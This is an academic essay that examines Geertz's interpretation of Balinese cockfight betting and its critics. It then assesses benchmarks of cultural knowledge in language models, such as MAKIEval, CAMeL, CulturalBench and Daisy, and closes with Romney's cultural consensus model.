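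When the birds are evenly matched, the side bets then move towards even money. A man who backs the favourite at 2 to 1 risks two ringgits to win one, so he breaks even only if the favourite wins two times in three. At 10 to 9, it needs to win only ten times in nineteen. The more evenly matched the birds, the closer to even the odds must be before anyone will back the favourite. Geertz found that most side bets in large fights settled three or four steps closer to even money than in small ones. Odds closer to even also put more money at stake, because the men bet the stated numbers. A single bet at 10 to 9 totals 19 ringgits, while one at 2 to 1 totals only 3.

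Geertz also counted how often the favourite won. If larger bets go with more equal birds, favourites should lose more of the large fights.

| Centre bet | Favourite won | Underdog won |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 ringgits | 19 | 10 |
| Up to 60 ringgits | 21 | 13 |
| Over 60 ringgits | 12 | 11 |
| Over 100 ringgits | 7 | 7 |

The results fit Geertz's claim, but they are weak evidence for it. He compared each group of fights with a fair coin, but he claims that large and small fights differ from each other. If bet size had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between the fights above and below 60 ringgits about one time in four. His case rests more on the side odds, the handicapping, and what the Balinese told him about both.

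### Money and status

Geertz took the phrase "deep play" from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used it for gambling at stakes so high that taking part is irrational. If a man with a thousand pounds bets five hundred at even money, each pound he might lose is worth more to him than each pound he might win. When both players are in this position, they can expect more pain than pleasure between them. Bentham thought the law should forbid such bets.

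Balinese men eagerly made large bets on cockfights. Geertz thought this was because they were also betting their status. Money mattered to them, so a man who risked a large sum in public also risked his pride and composure. If his cock lost, the defeat was an insult in front of people who knew what it meant. But his actual rank stayed the same, because people in Bali inherited their rank.

The evidence for this explanation is who bet against whom. Four large descent groups competed for influence in the village. A man almost never bet against a cock from his own kin group, and in a deep match he nearly always backed it, whatever he thought of its chances. If his own kin were not involved, he supported their allies, and against outsiders he supported the village. An owner's allies put up the entire centre bet, and if they could not raise the money there was no bet.

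Men who had formally broken off relations bet very heavily against each other. A man with loyalties on both sides tended to wander off for a cup of coffee. The Balinese word for a bet against one's own side, *mpura*, also meant "pardon me", and such a bet in a deep match often marked the formal start of a feud. A man could borrow money before a match but could not bet on credit, so he never owed money to an enemy. When neither cock had a group behind it, the match was dull and few people bet. Men remembered for years whose cock they had beaten, but they seldom remembered how much they had won.

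These facts are strong evidence that the men were not mainly after money. Someone who wanted to make a profit would bet against his cousin's bird whenever it was the weaker one. A few gamblers in the area did this, mostly in the small fights, and other cockfighters looked down on them and won their money. The regulars in the deep matches gained or lost little in the long run because the birds were so equal.

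Geertz concluded that a cockfight is deeper when the birds' owners are close in status, or are enemies, and when their status is high. Deeper fights have better and more evenly matched birds, heavier betting and more emotion. He meant that these features go together, and did not say which causes which. Readers have to take much of the evidence on trust, because Geertz listed seventeen facts about betting but left out most of the supporting examples and numbers to save space.

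### From the bets to a text

After arguing that cockfighting is about status, Geertz asked what the fights accomplish, given that they change nobody's rank. He answered by comparing them to works of art. In ordinary life, he wrote, Balinese men avoid open conflict and cover envy with politeness. A cockfight displays the feelings beneath this politeness without the consequences they would have elsewhere.

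He supported this reading with facts about language and custom. The Balinese word for a cock can also mean a hero, a champion or a bachelor. Men spent hours grooming their birds and bathed them in the same mixture of warm water, herbs, flowers and onions used for infants. Yet the Balinese found anything animal-like in people disgusting. They did not let babies crawl, and they filed children's teeth so they would not look like fangs. Geertz inferred that a man who identifies with his cock identifies with both what he would like to be and what he most fears.

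Geertz called the Balinese cockfight "a story they tell themselves about themselves", and described a people's culture as a collection of texts that the anthropologist reads over their shoulders. In his view, a Balinese man who watches fight after fight learns about his own feelings, as a theatregoer might from *Macbeth*. Geertz did not think the cockfight was the key to everything in Bali, since the consecration of a priest presents rank as calm and close to the divine, and temple festivals stress the unity of the village.

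The Balinese themselves supported only part of this. Nearly everyone Geertz asked said that cockfighting was like playing with fire without getting burned, and he reports that they could explain the rivalries behind the betting much as he did. This supports his claim about status well. But he quotes nobody who went to cockfights to learn about their own feelings. The closest example is his landlord, who used to moan that he himself was "cock crazy".

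The American anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano pressed this point in *Hermes' Dilemma* (1986) by asking whose view Geertz was reporting. Geertz's account of the police raid includes individuals, such as the host with his tea and the village chief, who jumped into the river and pretended to have been bathing. When Geertz turns to interpretation, he stops mentioning individuals and attributes to "the Balinese" whatever feelings his reading requires. Crapanzano concluded that Geertz had constructed both the native and the native's point of view. The criticism is fair to make of Geertz's comparison with *Macbeth*. It is less convincing about the betting, because there Geertz describes what men in particular relationships did and how they explained it.

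Crapanzano later widened his criticism to other writers who treat ethnography as text, and to many of their critics. In *Textualización, mistificación y el poder de la estructura* (2008), he argues that they suffer from a "textual illusion", in which they frame a text in a way that hides its effects and the circumstances of its production.

Roger Keesing, another anthropologist, warned that fieldworkers may mistake an ordinary figure of speech for a belief about the nature of the world, because they often know the local language imperfectly and hope to find something exotic. English speakers, for example, call a boastful man cocky without feeling any attachment to roosters. The Balinese word for a cock is therefore weak evidence of how men felt about their birds, and the hours they spent grooming them are better evidence. Keesing also saw no reason to expect all members of a society to share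 the same meanings.

### What the cockfight essay leaves in the background

In *Balinese Cockfights and the Seduction of Anthropology* (1982), William Roseberry objected that Geertz had separated the cockfight from history and power. He argued that a text is a finished product, so anthropologists who treat culture as a text tend not to ask who made it and under what conditions. Geertz's own essay contains much of the material for this objection. Before the Dutch invasion of 1908, a man had a civic duty to bring a cock to important fights. Princes sponsored the sport, and taxes on it were a major source of public revenue. The Dutch later banned most fights, as did the Indonesian republic. When Geertz was there, small traders organised most fights because it was good for business.

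These facts hardly affect Geertz's reading, and neither does the exclusion of women, who did not even watch the cockfights. Balinese men and women did most other things together, and Geertz says in a footnote that the cockfight is the most striking exception. This raises the question of who "they" are in the story he says they tell themselves, since half of the adults were not in the audience.

The anthropologist Sidney Mintz warned in *Sweetness and Power* (1985, quoted in Giri 2020) that scholars who assume a people share one uniform web of meaning may fail to see how meanings arise and spread. He suspected that meaning and power are most closely connected in this process.

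Geertz supplied these facts himself, and he warned in "Thick Description" against losing sight of politics and economics, but his essay on the cockfight leaves this history out of its interpretation. If princes once required men to attend and taxed the fights, then rulers are part of the reason cockfighting became so important in Bali. Geertz explained what the fights meant to the men at the ringside, but not how they came to have that meaning. The omission does not refute his account of the betting in 1958.

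### Geertz's standards for a good interpretation

Geertz thought "verification" was too strong a word for what anthropologists do and preferred "appraisal". He wrote that any ethnographic account should be judged by whether it sorts winks from twitches, and real winks from imitations. His analysis of betting at Balinese cockfights does well by this standard. Two men may shout "five" at the same moment for the same underdog, one because his cousin owns it and the other because he hopes to make money. Geertz's account explains how a Balinese observer would tell the two bets apart.

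Geertz added that an interpretation should be judged by whether it brings readers into touch with the lives of strangers, not by comparing it with data stripped of all meaning. This standard is vague, since a good novelist can make readers feel close to people who never existed.

Geertz had said that coherence could not be the main test of an interpretation. This is a problem for "Deep Play", because part of the essay's appeal is how well everything fits. For example, Geertz observed that each match is complete in itself and unconnected to the next, and he linked this to a Balinese experience of time as alternating "full" and "empty" moments. The parallel is attractive, but by his own standard it needs support beyond its neatness.

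Geertz described interpretation as guessing at meanings, assessing the guesses, and drawing conclusions from the better ones. His model was medical diagnosis, in which a doctor usually decides from a patient's symptoms that the patient has measles, rather than predicting it. He acknowledged that an interpreter may be like the peasant who shoots holes in a fence and then paints a bull's-eye around each one. To guard against this, he required that the same theoretical ideas keep producing defensible interpretations of new events. Ideas that cannot do this are seldom disproved, but they become strained and most people eventually stop using them.

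In two weeks of December 1965, after Geertz's fieldwork in Tihingan and a failed coup in Jakarta, between forty and eighty thousand people were killed in Bali, largely by other Balinese. In the last footnote of "Deep Play", Geertz wrote that the massacre seems less like a contradiction of the laws of nature to someone who has looked at Bali through its cockfights. He denied that the cockfights had caused the killings or could have been used to predict them. The massacre therefore does little to confirm his reading, which would have been just as defensible if Bali had remained peaceful.

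A cockfight elsewhere in Indonesia is a better test. *Deep Pockets* describes a ring that Lindquist visited on the island of Kundur, about forty years after Geertz's time in Bali. It stood beside a large brothel complex, with a uniformed policeman at the entrance. Most of the gamblers were visitors from Singapore, where they could not bet this way, and many of the Indonesians at the ringside were migrant workers who travelled to and from Malaysia. Lindquist argues that these people shared no system of values that the fight could express, and that the event is better understood through inequality and the nearby border.

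His case limits how far Geertz's reading extends, but it fits Geertz's account of betting fairly well. Geertz wrote that a match with no local rivalry behind it bores everyone except the owners and a few addicted gamblers. On Kundur, the noise came from six men from Singapore who had bet on the fight. When it ended, one of them banged his head against the fence and two raised their arms in triumph, but most of the fifty or so people at ringside did not seem especially excited. A single afternoon is a weak test, but it is the kind Geertz asked for.

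Geertz did not expect any interpretation to be final. He illustrated this with a story about an Englishman in India who is told that the world rests on a platform, the platform on an elephant, and the elephant on a turtle. When the Englishman asks what is under the turtle, the answer is another turtle, and after that "turtles all the way down". Geertz said that he had never got to the bottom of anything he had written about, and that the deeper an analysis goes, the less complete it is. He regarded turning culture into traits and counting them as a way of evading this problem. He expected anthropologists to make progress by arguing more precisely, but never to agree completely.

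Geertz nevertheless thought that interpretations could be assessed. He criticised interpretive scholars who treat a reading as something one either grasps or does not, or who rely on their own sensitivity as proof. He saw no reason in principle why a cultural interpretation should be less open to explicit standards than a biological observation, but anthropologists had almost no terms in which to state such standards. He also quoted the economist Robert Solow, who said that giving up on objectivity because it can never be complete is like performing surgery in a sewer because no operating theatre is perfectly sterile.

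Shankman (1984), in *The Thick and the Thin*, objected that this leaves a reader with no way to choose between two thick descriptions of the same event. The cockfight shows that he was only partly right. Geertz's standards can settle disputes such as whether status or profit better explains the betting, because the two explanations lead to different expectations about how a man bets when his cousin owns the weaker bird. The betting records give good grounds for preferring status.

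Every fact about the betting fits two views of what the cockfights do for the men who attend. One is that they let rivals release their hostility safely, which is close to what the Balinese meant by playing with fire. Geertz granted that the fights do a little of this, but insisted that their real function is to display the passions. To choose between the two views, an investigator might ask the men what they felt after a deep match, or record whether quarrels in the village became less frequent. Geertz presented no systematic evidence of either kind.

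## Culture defined as a set of named things

Most benchmark builders ask simple questions, such as which things a model mentions when it writes about Indonesia, rather than harder ones, such as what a cockfight does for the men who attend it. A cultural entity is a named thing that a benchmark labels as belonging to a culture, such as a dish, a festival, a garment or a person. An entity-based definition is the working assumption that a list of these entities can represent the culture. Researchers who rely on it often state its limits. *MAKIEval*, for instance, covers only observable things, such as food and books, and leaves out values, political ideology and moral reasoning.

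### How MAKIEval scores a text

The researchers first asked models to write about 50 words on an everyday scene, such as a person having dinner. Some prompts name a country, some only hint at one with a common first name such as Juan, and neutral prompts do neither. The topics are food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. The researchers wrote the prompts in 13 languages, covered 19 countries and regions, and had each of seven models respond to every prompt 500 times.

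Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then lists the entities in each text and labels them as specific ("Kung Pao chicken") or general ("vegetable"). Native speakers checked samples in English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and the F1 scores were between 91% and 95%. Most errors were extra items, such as cutlery that the model listed as food.

Next, a program looks up each entity in Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Every Wikidata entry has an identification number and labels in many languages, so the program can treat the Chinese and English names of a dish as the same thing without translating them. Some words match several entries. "Lemon" is both a fruit and a film title, so the program follows the links from each entry to broader categories and keeps the entry that leads to food. It also copies the country of origin or, for books and music, the nationality of the author or performer.

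The program can now calculate four scores. Suppose an English prompt about dinner in China produces five different entities across all responses: Kung Pao chicken, mapo tofu, spaghetti, soup and vegetables. The same prompt in Chinese produces Kung Pao chicken, mapo tofu and hot pot.

| Score | Calculation | Result for the English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Specific entities ÷ all entities | 3/5 = 0.6 |
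| Diversity | Number of different entities | 5 |
| Culture specificity | Entities from the country in the prompt ÷ all entities | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Culture consensus | Entities in both languages' lists ÷ entities in either list | 2/6 ≈ 0.33 |

Formally, granularity is the sum of Gran(e) over E, divided by the size of E, where E is the set of entities and Gran(e) is 1 for a specific entity and 0 for a general one. Consensus is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of entities from two languages.

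Granularity depended mainly on the language of the prompt. Most models named more specific things in Chinese than in English or Turkish, whichever country they were writing about. This may be a feature of the languages, or the models may write less well in some of them. Diversity ranged from about one entity to more than a hundred. In one extreme case, an English prompt about books and the United States produced *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. Prompts in a country's own language gave slightly more diversity on average (26.5 entities against 23.6), with many exceptions.

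Language also affected where the entities came from. Neutral prompts in Turkish tended to produce Turkish entities, and neutral prompts in Chinese tended to produce Chinese ones. Naming a country raised specificity most when the prompt was in English. Consensus was low, averaging 0.11 to 0.21 depending on the model, so what a model writes about dinner in Iran depends a good deal on the language of the request. If two lists are equally long, a consensus of 0.2 means that they share a third of their entries.

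*MAKIEval* treats high consensus as a sign of stable cultural knowledge. But a model that, in every language, described every Japanese diner as eating sushi would get perfect scores for consensus, granularity and specificity. Only its diversity score of 1 would show that it always names the same food, so the four scores are more informative together than alone.

Depending on the topic, 26% to 36% of the extracted entities matched nothing in Wikidata. The researchers looked through these and found that the models had often invented books, songs and dishes. However, a real dish missing from Wikidata would also be excluded from the scores.

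### Arab and Western entities

*MAKIEval* lets models write freely partly because earlier tests relied on fixed lists and fill-in-the-blank prompts. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) built one such test, CAMeL, to find out whether models adapt to Arab settings when they write in Arabic. They collected 20,368 entities of eight types, including personal names, dishes, towns and places of worship. Many came from Wikidata, which already listed a country or nationality for towns, authors and sports clubs. For types that Wikidata covered poorly, the researchers searched Arabic web pages for phrases such as "sister named", which usually comes before a woman's name.

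Two students who were native speakers of Arabic sorted what the searches had found into Arab, Western, other foreign, not specific to a culture, and not an entity. Their kappa was 0.93, but the rule for clothes applied different standards to Arab and Western garments. A garment counted as Arab if it was traditional or ethnic dress in the Arab world, such as a dishdasha, and as Western if it was a style common in the West, such as a hoodie. A hoodie therefore counted as Western even if a student in Cairo wore it to class every day.

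The researchers took 250 sentences from Twitter that suited only an Arab entity and replaced the entity with a blank. In one, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and says what they made today. The Cultural Bias Score compares every Arab entity with every Western entity of the same type. It is the percentage of these pairs in which the model gives the Western entity a higher probability of filling the blank. Suppose a model gives two Arab dishes probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, and two Western dishes 0.03 and 0.02. The Western dish has the higher probability in two of the four pairs, so the score is 50%. Since only an Arab dish fits the sentence, a model that used the context well would score close to 0.

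The 16 models mostly scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on sentences with no cultural context. Even models trained only on Arabic text did poorly. A model with no preference would score 50%, so these results are better evidence that the models ignored the context than that they preferred Western entities, as Naous and colleagues conclude. Other parts of the study support that conclusion more directly. Some models suggested an alcoholic drink when the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer, and their stories described Arab men as poor more often than Western men. The researchers also scored simple statistical models of six Arabic text collections and found that Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, mostly because many of its articles are about Western subjects.

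These models are now several years old, and later work has changed how to read the results. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) introduced CAMeL-2, a larger version of CAMeL with 58,086 entities in both Arabic and English. In one test, a model had to find the entity in a short passage. When the passage was in Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B found 81% of Arab place names and 96% of Western ones. In English, it found about 99% of the Arab names and nearly 100% of the Western ones. If the model had simply known too little about Arab places, it should have had trouble in both languages.

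Naous and Xu traced much of the difference to the Arabic language. The name of the dish makloube is also an Arabic word meaning "flipped", whereas the Arabic word for lasagna means only lasagna. Models did badly on many of the names most frequent in web text because these were often common words with other meanings. In Arab countries where many places have such names, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Languages such as Persian and Urdu cause similar trouble because they also use the Arabic script. The name of the Moroccan town Ouezzane, for example, looks the same as the Persian word for "weight".

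The way models process text makes this worse. Models receive text in pieces called tokens, and they did worst on names that formed a single token, where the town and the ordinary word have the same token. A gap in performance between Arab and Western entities can therefore come from ambiguous spelling rather than ignorance of Arab culture, though this is still a real problem for Arabic speakers. Ambiguous spelling does not explain the whole gap, since the models also had difficulty choosing Arab food and drinks in English.

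### Different names in the same sums

If entities affect how well a model reads a sentence, they may also affect tasks that have nothing to do with culture. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Cultural Translation* with 1,198 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They replaced the names, foods, places and other entities in each problem with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname, but kept the numbers and calculations the same. Each of 14 models attempted every problem three times and got credit for it only if all three answers were right.

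Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the least and Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, lost the most. Mistral Saba, whose training included text from the Middle East and South Asia, did better on the Pakistani problems than some larger models. These are all older models, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current ones.

The drop is also hard to interpret, because some replacements changed more than a name. In one original problem, Lisa and Peter sell 64 chocolate bars door to door, and the model has to work out how many are in a box. In the Pakistani version, two women sell 64 *sai bhaji*, a cooked dish of spinach and lentils that people do not count in pieces. In other problems, the researchers replaced "wife" with terms such as *jija*, which means a sister's husband. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from problems that would also puzzle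 a Pakistani reader. Giving both versions to readers in Pakistan would help show how much of the drop has this cause.

The substitution followed the researchers' rule, since chocolate bars and sai bhaji are both food items. But two things in the same category can have quite different uses, which is a general weakness of entity lists.

### Culture symbols and Geertz's symbols

For Geertz, a symbol got its meaning from use, whereas the "culture symbols" in *CULTURE-GEN* are names that a model associates with a country. Li and colleagues deliberately used no human labels or outside database to decide where a symbol belonged. For two of their three models, they calculated the probability the model gave to a sentence linking the symbol to each country or region. They assigned the symbol to every country or region that scored above average, if the model had also produced it in a text about that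 place.

This is a sensible way to identify a model's associations, and it allows several countries to share a dish or a religion. It produced more than 15,000 culture symbols for Mistral-7B alone. In the paper's example, "Ariana Grande" and "songs by Ariana Grande" are both symbols for the topic of favourite music.

The difference from Geertz's usage is clearest in the example of Cohen's sheep, which meant different things to Cohen, the Berbers and the French. A program that extracted entities from their three accounts would find sheep in each and record complete agreement.

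The number of symbols is also hard to interpret. If it measured knowledge, it should rise with how often web text mentions a country together with the topic. In one comparison, it rose with mentions for Mistral-7B but fell for Llama 2. Li and colleagues did not have the models' training data, so the cause is unclear.

Besides counting the things that models named, *CULTURE-GEN* examines how the models introduced them, which comes closer to what interested Geertz. For almost every country in Central Asia, South Asia and the Islamic parts of Africa, GPT-4 nearly always used the word "traditional" or the name of the culture when it described a neighbour's clothes. For some regions, models also tended to add explanations in brackets, as if for readers who didn't know the culture, such as "harira (a rich lentil soup)" for an Algerian neighbour's dinner.

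Li and colleagues argue that such wording divides the world into people the text is for and people it is about. A list of entities could not have produced this finding about what wording conveys, because harira is the same entity with or without the explanation. The extraction step discarded phrases such as "traditional Albanian music" because they named nothing specific.

### A database entry for the Balinese cockfight

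The Balinese cockfight falls outside *MAKIEval*'s six topics, but the fields the framework stores for other entities show roughly what an entry on the cockfight would contain.

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number |
| Labels | "Balinese cockfight" and its equivalents in other languages |
| Description | A fight between two cocks on which spectators bet |
| Country of origin | Indonesia |
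| Granularity | Specific |

This entry is useful because it would let a program recognise the cockfight in texts in many languages, connect it to Indonesia, and detect when a model never mentions it or places it in the wrong country. But the country field fits badly, since the Balinese held cockfights before Indonesia existed.

The entry would omit nearly everything that Geertz learned about the betting. Suppose two models each write a story about a Balinese man at a high-stakes cockfight. In one story he backs his cousin's weaker bird because he would be ashamed not to. In the other he bets against his cousin to make some money, and his cousin doesn't mind. A villager in Tihingan would have found the second story very strange, because such a bet often marked the start of a feud. Both stories mention the same entity, so they would get the same scores. A longer description in the entry would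 make no difference, because none of the four scores depends on the description.

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of cultural databases, arguing that a collection of isolated facts loses the order and setting of customs, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding in Indonesia. They instead had GPT-4o write chains of if-then statements about what people do. One such statement could be "If a man's cousin has a cock in a big fight, the man bets on it."

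This would preserve much more of Geertz's account and be enough to identify the strange story. It is also the kind of rule Ward Goodenough wanted anthropologists to write down, and it does not explain why the man would be ashamed to bet the other way. The chains also varied greatly with the language GPT-4o wrote them in. Egyptian evaluators judged 57% of the English statements about Egypt specific to their country, but only 13% of the Arabic ones.

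### Missing entries and shared dishes

A model can get credit only for things somebody has already recorded. Dev and colleagues recommend Wikidata as a starting point because it covers so much, but they warn that databases and language models both reflect only what people have digitized. This affects some cultures far more than others. More than 13 million people speak Haitian Creole, but in *Evaluating Cultural Awareness of LLMs for Haitian Creole*, Clervilsson and Guo (2026) found only one usable entry when they searched Wikidata for Haitian food.

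Clervilsson and Guo had native speakers compile most of the lists by hand instead. They counted a model's answer as Haitian only if it exactly matched a listed form. This makes the results easy to reproduce, but a correct answer can fail because it is a regional name that people say more often than they write. *MAKIEval* left out Hausa and Yoruba because the open models wrote such poor text in them. Entity-based tests are therefore hardest to run for some of the languages where they are most needed.

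Fixed categories can fail to fit a culture even when the records are good. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) lists who or what fills each of 27 roles from mythology, such as the sun god, in ten cultures. Four of the 270 places are empty, including the flood in Finnish and Japanese mythology and the forest spirit in Egyptian. The researchers rightly exclude these cases when they score the models' answers, but a less careful builder might have filled the gaps with the closest match. A fixed set of categories also has no place for something that matters in only one culture.

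Labeling each item with a country also makes the test count ordinary meals as errors. People eat couscous across North Africa, so if its entry named only Morocco, a model would lose marks for mentioning it in a text about Algiers. Spaghetti lowers the specificity score of a text about any country except Italy, although people eat it in Tokyo and Lagos. A model can raise its score by describing people who use only their own country's products, which is not how most people live. Using nationality to stand for culture causes further problems when the test concerns knowledge or opinions.

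A model can also name something correctly without understanding it. In one prompt, Clervilsson and Guo state that every Haitian household cooks a certain dish on 1 January and ask the model to name it. The dish is *soup joumou*, a pumpkin soup with which Haitians celebrate their independence from France, declared on 1 January 1804. A model gets full credit for the name, even if it would give the wrong reason for the custom.

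### The argument for counting entities

The same Haitian study shows why researchers still make such lists. It compared two sizes of the French company Mistral's model and found that the larger one named Haitian things much less often than the medium one, even when the prompt made the Haitian setting clear. The medium model did better on French culture than on Haitian culture. A list of dishes and musicians was enough to show that a developer would have been wrong to assume that a larger model would serve Haitian users better.

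Entities have other practical advantages. Two people can usually agree on whether a text mentions couscous, and anyone can read and criticize CAMeL's published rule for clothes. An ethnographer may need a year or more to learn what a dish means to the people who serve it, and no developer could wait that long for each of 19 countries. Knowing a name is also often necessary for understanding, though not sufficient. A model that has never encountered soup joumou can hardly explain what it commemorates.

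Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *Daisy*, defend measurement on more general grounds. They accept that social scientists have good reasons to warn against reducing culture to numbers. But they call avoiding systematic assessment "untenable", because developers need measurements to train and evaluate models. Without them, they argue, models will default to the narrow, mostly Western culture that dominates their training data.

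Their own benchmark relies on the Danish Culture Canon, a list of 108 works that expert committees drew up for the Danish government in 2006. The works range from Bronze Age finds to pop songs and furniture. The researchers took the Wikipedia page for each work and had a language model, Gemma 3 27B, write questions with short answers. A native Danish speaker with a background in anthropology then checked or corrected each question-answer pair, which left 741 pairs. One question is who designed the Panton chair, and the answer is Verner Panton. Others are about the size of an artwork or the number of notes in a piece of music.

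Nielsen and colleagues chose the canon because it has official standing and they distrusted the alternatives. An earlier Danish test had let the public write the questions, and one person asked what Danish families are like, which invites a stereotype. The researchers admit that the canon reflects its committees' values, favours established art over everyday life, and contains nothing later than 2006.

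All five models did badly on the test. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 of 0.27, which here measures how many words its answers shared with the gold answers. Some of this may be due to the scoring. The instructions for writing questions require full names, such as Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig for the Danish hymn writer, but the models were instructed to give names in their usual Danish form. If the gold answer is the full name, a model that correctly answers "N.F.S. Grundtvig" gets an F1 of only 0.33. But many answers were wrong, and one model attributed the Panton chair to a Hanna Panton. Danish Wikipedia was very probably in the models' training data, so the test found facts that they had seen but could not reliably produce.

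Nielsen and colleagues argue convincingly that measuring is better than not measuring. This justifies having some test of Danish culture, but it does not settle whether the dimensions of a painting belong in one. Geertz also counted things, including the favourites that won and lost at the cockfights he recorded, but he chose what to count with some idea of what it meant to the men who were betting. The choice of what to test matters because developers tend to improve whatever they measure.

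The instructions for writing *Daisy*'s questions also give examples of questions to avoid. One asks what inspired the Danish artist Asger Jorn to paint *Stalingrad*. Its answer, which mentions Picasso, Jorn's thoughts about history and politics, and a friend's descriptions of the battle, is too long to mark automatically. The instructions allow a question about the year a statue went up, which, unlike the question about Jorn, doesn't ask what a work meant to the person who made it.

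## Culture defined as shared knowledge, and the question of who shares it

The things that everyone in a place takes for granted are harder to look up than the year a statue went up, and they matter more to someone who lives there. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains questions about this kind of knowledge. One is about how diners in a Hong Kong restaurant signal that they want more water for their tea, which they usually do by taking the lid off the teapot. Others are about when to arrive at a birthday party in Peru and what not to give a Russian friend.

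The benchmark comes close to Ward Goodenough's definition of culture as what people have to know or believe to behave acceptably, since a newcomer who knew all the answers would seldom cause offence. The teapot question even concerns a signal that depends on a public code, as a wink does. But on this definition, knowledge counts as culture only if the members of a group share it, so a benchmark builder has to decide who belongs to the group and how many of them must agree.

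### A vote among five people

Chiu and colleagues asked people to think of situations from their daily lives, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. A language model turned each situation into a question with four options. The participant then tested the question on a model and could revise it to make it harder, for example by asking which of four customs is *not* common. This produced more than 3,600 questions, and the researchers kept about 3,000 that concerned a particular country or region.

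For each region, they then recruited five people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. The recruits had to hold the relevant nationality and to have lived mainly in the region before they were 18. They could tick more than one option, say that none was right, or say that they did not know. An option counted as correct if at least four of the five ticked it, and the researchers dropped every question that had no such option. This removed more than 40% of the candidate questions and left 1,696, covering 45 countries and regions. Of these, 142 have several correct answers, since people in China, for instance, use spoons as well as chopsticks.

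The benchmark has two versions. In the easy one, a model picks one of the four options. In the hard one, it judges each option separately as true or false, and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. The researchers added the hard version because the easy one allows a shortcut. A program scored 40% on it without reading the question, by choosing the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name. Random guessing would score 25%.

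All 29 models they tested are several generations old, so their results are dated. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 89.6% on the easy version and about 61% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4% on both. Part of o1's drop comes from the strict scoring. If a model judges each option correctly 88.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all four right about 61% of the time.

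On the hard version, the models averaged 21% on questions with several correct answers and 50% on questions with one. For people the difference was only about 6 percentage points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models tended to settle on the single most typical answer, such as "chopsticks", and miss other correct ones, such as "spoon". Average scores also varied by region, from 58% for North America to 38% for the Middle East and West Asia. Models did not do visibly better on their developers' home regions. On Western Europe, the French company Mistral's large model scored 45% and GPT-4o scored 56%.

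The gold answers depend heavily on who voted. More than 98% of the annotators for North Africa were under 40, and over half were students. One question asks how young people among the Yoruba of Nigeria greet their elders, but the five Nigerians who checked it did not have to be Yoruba. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers could select annotators more finely through Prolific. When British recruits could not answer questions about Welsh customs, the researchers asked people living in Wales. A question about the same custom could therefore fail with one panel and pass with another.

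Such a vote also cannot show that Nigerians or Peruvians share a culture, because it keeps only the questions on which five people agreed. The finished benchmark would show just as much agreement for a country whose people disagreed about most things.

### Inferring the answers from agreement

Anthropologists who accept Goodenough's definition have a similar difficulty in the field. When they ask several informants the same questions, they get different answers, and they don't know which answers are correct or which informants know most. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder 1986) begins with Goodenough's claim that culture consists of knowledge, and proposes a mathematical model that estimates the correct answers and each informant's knowledge from the pattern of agreement alone.

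They explain the idea with tennis. If a researcher asks tennis players and non-players about the rules, the players will agree with one another more because they know the answers, while people who guess will agree only by chance. Agreement can therefore indicate knowledge, even to a researcher who knows nothing about tennis.

The model has three assumptions. First, each question has one correct answer for all the informants, meaning that they share a culture as far as these questions go. Second, informants answer independently of one another. Third, the questions are equally difficult, so informant *i* has the same probability of knowing the answer to each. This probability is the informant's competence, D<sub>i</sub>. An informant who does not know the answer picks one of the L options at random.

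Suppose two informants each have a competence of 0.8 and a question has four options. Their answers can match in three ways:

- Both know the answer, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.08.
- Neither knows it and both happen to guess the same option, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.01.

They should therefore give the same answer 73% of the time. In general, the expected match rate M for informants *i* and *j* is

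M = D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub> + (1 − D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>)/L,

and solving for the competences gives

D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub> = (LM − 1)/(L − 1).

The ethnographer sees only the match rate and has to infer the informants' competences from it. With L = 4 and M = 0.73, the product of the two competences is (2.92 − 1)/3 = 0.64. If the informants are equally competent, each has a competence of 0.8. But the product would also be 0.64 if one knew all the answers and the other knew only 64% of them, so two informants are not enough to determine each one's competence.

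A third informant solves the problem. Suppose the products are 0.72 for Ana and Berta, 0.54 for Ana and Carlos, and 0.48 for Berta and Carlos. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Berta's is then 0.8 and Carlos's 0.6. With more than three informants, there are more pairs than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that best fit all the match rates.

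The model then estimates the answers, giving more weight to the people who know more. Suppose an informant with a competence of 0.8 calls a statement true and one with a competence of 0.2 calls it false. A majority vote would be tied. Counting lucky guesses, the first informant is right 90% of the time and the second 60%. These two responses have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 if the statement is true, and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 if it is false. If the statement was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the odds are now six to one that it is true.

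Romney and colleagues tried the method on a quiz whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they inferred from agreement among the students correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. The exception was a false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students thought was true.

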